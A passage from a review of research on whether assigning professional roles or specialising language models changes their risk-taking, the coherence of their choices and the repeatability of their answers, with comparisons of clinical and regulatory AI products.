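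Qwen3-Max, by contrast, gave widely varying danger ratings to identical drone flights, with a standard deviation of about half their average, but it always made the same decision when its ratings were similar. A specialised agent could become erratic in how it judges danger, which would call for better information, or in how it acts on the same judgement, which would call for a clearer rule.

Models can give repeatable answers in serious medical decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested twelve models on clinical cases, presenting each case to each model ten times. It measures variation by entropy, which is 0 if all ten answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Eleven of the twelve models had a median entropy of 0. The physicians on the paper's panel disagreed strongly with one another, with a median entropy of 0.855, but the models varied no more on the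 cases that divided the physicians. The paper had no low-stakes cases for comparison, so it shows that repeatability was high but not how risk affects it.

Sun and colleagues' main finding was that every model except Grok 4 kept its place in the order from most cautious to boldest across the three tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the tasks is a perfect 1 without Grok 4 and about 0.62 with it.

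The order among the other five is unlikely to be a coincidence. If all the orders were random, the chance of at least five of the six models lining up in all three tasks would be no more than 1 in 2,400. But six models are too few to show how common exceptions are. With one exception in six, the true share of models that behave like Grok 4 could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent.

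A model that keeps its place in the order of general caution may still respond sharply to rising danger in one task and gradually in another. Sun and colleagues measured how sharply each model became more cautious as its danger rating rose, and the order of the models on this measure changed from task to task. The 100 people who did the same tasks covered a much wider range of caution than the models did. A small shift caused by a role could therefore change a model's place in the order without making it unusual by human standards.

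A poker experiment shows how much the response to risk can depend on the model. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) seated six copies of one model at a table, each with 1,000 chips. They raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fewer hands as the blind rose, by about 4.8 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 mainly responded by raising less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

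Playing more cautiously wasn't necessarily better. Each player has to post the big blind once every six hands, so at the top level even a player that always folds soon loses a fifth of its starting chips. A company whose agent became more cautious in this way would have to ask whether caution suited the task, separately from whether the agent was consistent.

### Crossing role with stakes

No published study appears to have varied the stakes and compared how coherent and repeatable the same model's choices are with and without a professional role. Several studies come close, and their shortcomings show what a proper experiment needs.

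*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) reports the closest experiment with fine-tuning. It trained the small model Mistral-7B to be harmless, helpful and honest, then asked how much of a sum the model would invest in an asset with even odds of doubling the investment or losing it. The trained model invested less than the original, and significantly less as the sums grew. But this asset gains nothing on average, so a risk-averse agent can coherently invest nothing, whatever the sum. The experiment therefore measured caution rather than consistency, and the training taught general values rather than a profession.

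Other experiments vary both the role prompt and the level of risk, but their prompts include instructions on how bold to be. In a foraging game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents receive instructions that range from cautious to bold and face a predator that poses a low or high threat. Agents that venture out go farther when the threat is low. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simulated race to develop AI in which replacing the most cautious role with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The paper treats such a role as a strong instruction about what to do, not as evidence of a stable preference. These results show that models follow instructions about risk, which an economist's job description doesn't normally include.

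Assigning a role can also change the stakes unintentionally. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, middle-income or poor person on three types of machine. The rich character had $10,000 and an instruction to preserve it, and the poor one had $50 and an instruction to take calculated risks. The poor character played for 34 times as long as the rich one, but because the budget and goal changed with the role, this comparison can't isolate the role's effect. Abdullahi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by varying profession and boldness separately, though their emergency and routine cases differed in more than severity.

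Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark contains one scenario with a real professional role. The model plays a senior fund manager responsible for teachers' pensions, who must choose between a steady fund and a riskier one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro were all more cautious than one would predict from the numbers alone, and this was the only scenario that shifted them. But the prompt changed the role, the beneficiaries and the subject at once, so any of these could have caused the shift.

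A better experiment would test one model with no role, with an irrelevant role of similar length, and with one or more professions. Each version would face the same questions at several levels of stakes. Only one kind of risk should change at a time, whether payoff size, price spread or severity of harm. The quantity that matters for Wen's claim is

(specialist at high stakes − specialist at low stakes) − (general model at high stakes − general model at low stakes)

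Suppose that the CCEI of Qwen2.5-7B as a mathematician fell from 0.980 to 0.780 when the stakes rose a thousandfold. The CCEI of the model without a profession fell by 0.178, so only 0.022 of the mathematician's 0.200 drop could be due to the role's effect at high stakes.

The difference may well be zero even if role and stakes both matter. Gemini 3.8 Flash became 0.39 tokens more cautious when it chose for a person instead of itself, and a further 0.67 when the person's tokens were worth money. Changing both at once made it 1.06 tokens more cautious, exactly the sum. Wen claims that specialisation does extra damage when risk is high, which would require the combined effect to be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

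Researchers would also need to score coherence, repeatability and caution separately. To score repeatability, they should choose sure amounts at similar distances from each version's switching point, just as triage cases should be equally close to the referral threshold.

Wang and colleagues' prompts cover much of this design. They tested 14 roles at normal stakes and tested three higher levels of stakes without those roles, but never combined the two. The combined experiment would compare two differences, which is noisier than comparing two averages, so it would need about 48 sets per condition to detect an extra CCEI loss of 0.01 in the risk task. That is twice the number they calculated for a simple comparison, but about half the number they ran.

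## Specialised and general systems in professional use

Companies usually choose between products, such as a clinical assistant and a general model with web search, rather than between two prompts for one model. Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 tested such products, mostly on accuracy or on which answers experts preferred. Few ran a product twice on the same cases, so there is more evidence on the quality of specialised products than on their consistency.

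### A clinical assistant tested twice

Doctorina is a medical assistant that questions a patient, then recommends a diagnosis, tests and treatment. Separate agents handle the reasoning, the conversation and the final advice, and they run on OpenAI models no newer than GPT-5. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues tested it on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish, with another model playing the patient (*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Eight physicians took 30 cases each, and four general models took all 150 with the instruction "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient." Physician reviewers checked the diagnoses and rated the proposed tests and treatment. The table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

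| | Correct main diagnosis | Tests | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Doctorina beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three measures, although it uses only older models. This suggests that a good specialised design can make up for an older base model. But Doctorina's lead over Kimi K3 was small enough to be due to chance, and Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on tests and treatment.

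Six of the paper's nine authors work for the company that makes Doctorina. The reviewers could see which system had written each answer, and they rated the general models in a separate round. The general models also had a one-sentence role, so the experiment compares a heavily specialised agent with four lightly specialised ones.

Nkansah and colleagues also ran Doctorina a second time. The main diagnosis was either right in both runs or wrong in both runs in 128 of the 150 cases (85.3 per cent). Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score is (2*p* − 1)² for an agent that succeeds on a case with probability *p*. Two runs of that agent differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the score equals 1 minus twice that probability. The 22 cases in which Doctorina's runs differed therefore imply an average score of about 0.71. An equally accurate agent that made its mistakes at random would score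 about 0.4.

Some of this variation had causes other than Doctorina's judgement. Some consultations ended in technical failures, and agreement rises to 88.1 per cent when these consultations are excluded. The simulated patient could also answer differently each time. However, two different wrong diagnoses counted as agreement, so the diagnoses may have varied more than the agreement rate shows.

Running Doctorina a second time changed whether its answer was right in 22 cases, compared with 29 if it had been replaced with Kimi K3. On treatment, Doctorina nearly tied with Claude Opus 5 in the first run but was clearly behind in the second, by 8.3 points. The general models ran only once, so the experiment can't show whether Doctorina's results are more or less repeatable than theirs.

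### Opposite results for OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a tool that answers physicians' clinical questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in practice. 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written them.

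Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence scored +38.8 on the quality of its sources. Many comparisons were ties, and physicians rated OpenEvidence as more accurate than Claude in only 38.1 per cent of their pairings.

OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, and the questions came from its own users. The authors, however, have no affiliation with the company and analysed the results with the systems' names hidden. Only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 physicians the company contacted completed the evaluation. On 187 questions from HealthBench, a public collection of health questions, OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell to +14.1, still the best of the four systems.

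Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than OpenEvidence and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 benchmark questions. According to the journal publisher JMIR, peer reviewers of a later version of the paper, which tested newer models, objected that general models had been trained on the benchmarks' answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had 12 physicians judge the answers. The general models did better on these too.

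Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. The 100 added questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT service, while their own came from OpenEvidence, and physicians may take different questions to each. Each kind of product won on questions from its own users. The judging also differed, as the 12 physicians came from one institution and scored each answer separately against set criteria, while Feng and colleagues' physicians compared two answers directly.

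Neither result is evidence about repeatability. Feng and colleagues set the general models' randomness to zero and report no repeat runs. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action (2025)* reports that a clinical assistant called DR. INFO scored 0.72 on 100 difficult HealthBench questions, compared with 0.49 for OpenEvidence and 0.48 for Pathway. In a partial retest in February 2026, OpenEvidence's scores were consistent with the first evaluation. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Doctorina's two runs had almost the same accuracy, 82.0 and 80.7 per cent, even though 22 cases changed.

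### Small specialised models for financial regulation

Specialisation has a much clearer advantage on a narrower task. In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop (2025) asked models to label the obligations on each of 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules, choosing from 164 labels. A second test used cryptocurrency rules and 190 labels. The specialised model was Mistral 3 Instruct, an open model with 24 billion parameters, which the company RegGenome had fine-tuned on expert-labelled pages.

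RegGenome is a spin-out from Cambridge Judge Business School. Ashton-Lelliott works for the company, and Wardrop founded the research project behind it. The table gives F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for some of the models. The last two columns are for the money-laundering test.

| Model | F1, money laundering | F1, cryptocurrency | Instability | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegGenome's specialist | 0.58 | 0.50 | Below 0.001 | $0.20 |
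| Mistral 3 Instruct, before fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.30 | Below 0.001 | $0.26 |
| Qwen 3, without reasoning | 0.33 | 0.30 | Below 0.001 | $0.38 |
| Qwen 3, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.028 | $1.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 | Below 0.001 | $18.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.051 | $16.00 |
| Grok-4 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.088 | $52.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.170 | $15.54 |

The results support the main accuracy claim. The specialist scored 0.58, 38 per cent higher than the best general model's 0.42, at an eightieth of the cost. The specialist scored only 0.31 before fine-tuning, so the gain must come from the training. But the general models are now out of date, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

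The paper's headline figure for cryptocurrency rules is a 72 per cent advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advantage over Grok-4, the best general model on that test, is 61 per cent.

The paper also reports that the specialist cut review time by up to 40 per cent compared with labelling every page from scratch. This figure is based on estimates by RegGenome's own annotators rather than a timed trial. They estimated that checking the specialist's labels would take 18 to 21 hours and checking Gemini's 24 to 27 hours, a saving of 22 to 25 per cent.

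The paper's claim about stability needs the most care. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop ran each hosted general model five times with identical prompts and listed its F1 score for every label. For two runs with lists *u* and *v*, they measured instability by the cosine distance

1 − *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|)

This measure is 0 when a model's relative strengths and weaknesses stay the same. It doesn't count changed answers, so it can't support the paper's statement that leading models give different answers "up to 100 times as often".

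Specialisation didn't cause the specialist's stability, because Mistral 3 Instruct was just as stable before fine-tuning. The other open models that answered without reasoning were equally stable. The researchers ran all of these models on a cloud machine they controlled, with a fixed random seed, so each run repeated nearly the same calculation. Claude Sonnet 4 was equally stable on the money-laundering rules even though it ran on its provider's servers, but its instability rose to 0.023 on the cryptocurrency rules.

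### Why a narrow task can still help

A narrow, fixed task can make a specialist more repeatable in ways that this test couldn't detect. The answer is short and comes from a closed list, so two runs have few places to diverge. Training on that list may also make the model assign a higher probability to one label. If a model picks one label with a probability of 95 per cent and another with 5 per cent, two runs agree about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the probabilities are 55 and 45 per cent.

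A model that does one job can be small enough for a company to run itself. The company can then fix the random seed and decide when to update the model, whereas a provider may change a hosted model without notice. This is an advantage, but a company could get it from a small general model too.

The Cambridge results fit the idea that models are more consistent when they have fewer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability was about 0.005 across 19 broad categories and 0.051 across the 164 detailed labels. Part of this increase may come from the measure itself. Each detailed label appeared about eight times on average, compared with 54 for each broad category, so one changed answer had a much larger effect on that label's F1 score.

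A fixed seed does little to guarantee consistent output once the input changes. The five runs used identical prompts, so the results don't show what happens when someone rewords an instruction. The specialist's accuracy also depended heavily on training for the exact task. Another version, which RegGenome trained on many other sets of labels, scored only 0.38 on the money-laundering rules.

### Specialisation is only one difference between products

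OpenEvidence and Claude differ in their underlying models, the documents they search and the way they present answers. Doctorina has its own instructions, agents and record of the consultation. Any of these differences could explain why one product is more accurate or more repeatable than another. Nkansah and colleagues suggest changing Doctorina's underlying models while keeping everything else the same, then removing its components one at a time. The Cambridge comparison came closest to isolating specialisation because it included the specialised system's base model.

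Published comparisons may also overstate how well specialised systems perform. In the three comparisons by Nkansah, Feng, and Ashton-Lelliott and their colleagues, the specialised system came first on the main measure, and its maker wrote, co-wrote or helped to run the study. A company has little reason to publish a comparison that its product loses, so nobody knows how many of these exist.

None of these studies varied the stakes, though Nkansah and colleagues came closest by dividing cases by complexity. From the simplest cases to the most complex, Doctorina's treatment score fell from 87.8 to 65.0 and the physicians' from 66.8 to 44.2, almost the same drop. The most complex group had only 15 cases, and a complex case isn't necessarily a dangerous one. The scores also measure quality rather than consistency, so the result is at best a weak hint that specialisation doesn't cause an extra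 loss in difficult conditions.

### Using a role only when it helps

Since expert roles improve some answers and damage others, Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to apply them selectively. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes questions suited to each of 12 roles.
2. It answers each question with and without the role.
3. It judges the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The role counts as helpful only if its answer wins both times.
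4. A small program called a gate learns to predict from a question whether the role will help.
5. An add-on to the model's weights learns to reproduce the winning answers without the role prompt.

When a user asks a question, the gate either switches on the add-on or leaves it off. The table gives an overall score out of 100 for general tasks, knowledge and safety.

| Model | No role | Matching role always on | PRISM |
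|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 70.3 |

PRISM avoided the worst damage. With the matching role always on, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.4 to 46.3 per cent, but with PRISM it stayed at 68.4. However, PRISM also lost the role's benefit for safety. The role raised Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 52.9 to 62.0 per cent, but with PRISM they stayed at 52.9. On two models trained to reason, PRISM changed little because its gate kept the add-on off for more than 97 per cent of questions.

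Hu and colleagues didn't test repeatability or coherence, and routing could make both worse. The gate uses the output of the model's first layer, where the exact wording of a question probably still matters a lot. Two versions of the same question could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold and be answered using different weights. In a budget task, the gate might activate the add-on in only some rounds, mixing two sets of priorities that are each coherent but conflict when combined. Researchers could check for this by rewording each question and counting how often the gate's output crosses the threshold.

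### General models that call specialists

Another option is to let general and specialised models share the work. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop recommend that general models extract and draft text while small specialised models classify it and handle the decision points. They report that using their specialised model in a three-step process would increase the number of correctly handled money-laundering documents by 64 per cent.

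This appears to be a calculation from the F1 scores rather than a trial of the whole process. It multiplies the scores for broad and detailed labels as if they were independent chances of success. But the test derived each broad label from the detailed one, so a model that got the detailed label right also got the broad one right. Multiplying the scores therefore counts some mistakes twice and exaggerates the specialist's advantage.

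Doctorina provides better evidence because it is a working system of specialised agents, and its two runs are a small but direct test of repeatability. Nkansah and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinical agent systems were modestly more accurate than the models alone but, in some settings, used more than ten times as much text.

Each extra step gives runs another chance to diverge. If each of three steps gives the same result 95 per cent of the time and they vary independently, the whole process gives the same result only about 86 per cent of the time. A highly consistent specialised model at the last step can't correct for an earlier general model that extracts a different passage on each run.

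### Retesting after every change

Retesting can stop a company from releasing a worse version of an agent, although it doesn't make the agent more consistent. Nkansah and colleagues recommend repeated runs for products with similar scores, and their results support this. The two runs they compared used the same version of the software. They excluded two more runs from a different version. Comparing all four might have shown how much a software change alters Doctorina's answers.

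The test also has to include enough cases to detect a change. With 150 cases, an agreement rate of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a fall to 80 per cent after an update could easily go unnoticed. A company that fine-tunes its own model should also test several training runs, because safety scores varied widely between otherwise identical runs in earlier experiments.

Customers can't always tell when a retest is due. Feng and colleagues had no version number for the OpenEvidence system they tested, so they could identify it only by its date. A hospital in that position would have to retest on a regular schedule with the same set of cases, including reworded ones.

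### Penalties for incoherent choices

Andrews proposes reducing incoherence during training. A developer would generate artificial choices, collect the model's answers and penalise contradictions between them. For budgets, the penalty is 1 − CCEI. For probabilities, it is the largest profit per unit staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model.

The model in the earlier example gives rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance each. Someone who stakes half a unit against each outcome wins 0.3 on the one that doesn't happen and loses 0.2 on the one that does. The profit is 0.1 either way, so the penalty is 0.1. Andrews also describes a penalty for investment choices that no single set of beliefs and no single utility function could explain.

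Andrews reports no training experiment, so his paper does not show whether penalising 1 − CCEI would make a specialised agent more coherent. He does cite some evidence for probabilities from Kim and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models to be more self-consistent and reduced one kind of contradiction in the models' predictions.

*GARP-EFM* objects that the penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways and that developers would have to decide how much weight to give it. The CCEI is also sensitive to the design of the test, so a model might improve on one set of prices and not on another. The paper's alternative, training on artificial purchases that already satisfy GARP, reduced its forecasting model's prediction errors by 17 to 31 per cent.

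A penalty on the CCEI alone might also lead a biotechnology expert to split every budget equally, regardless of prices or the laboratory's needs, because doing so earns a perfect score. Developers would therefore have to reward good purchases too. The penalty wouldn't make an economist and a biotechnology expert agree with each other, because Andrews would test each role separately.

Longer reasoning may be a cheaper way to improve coherence. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models violated the standard axioms of rational choice less often when they reasoned for longer. But in the Cambridge test, Qwen 3 was less stable with reasoning than without it. Reasoning could make an agent's choices more coherent within one run but more variable between runs, so a developer who adds it should measure coherence and repeatability separately.
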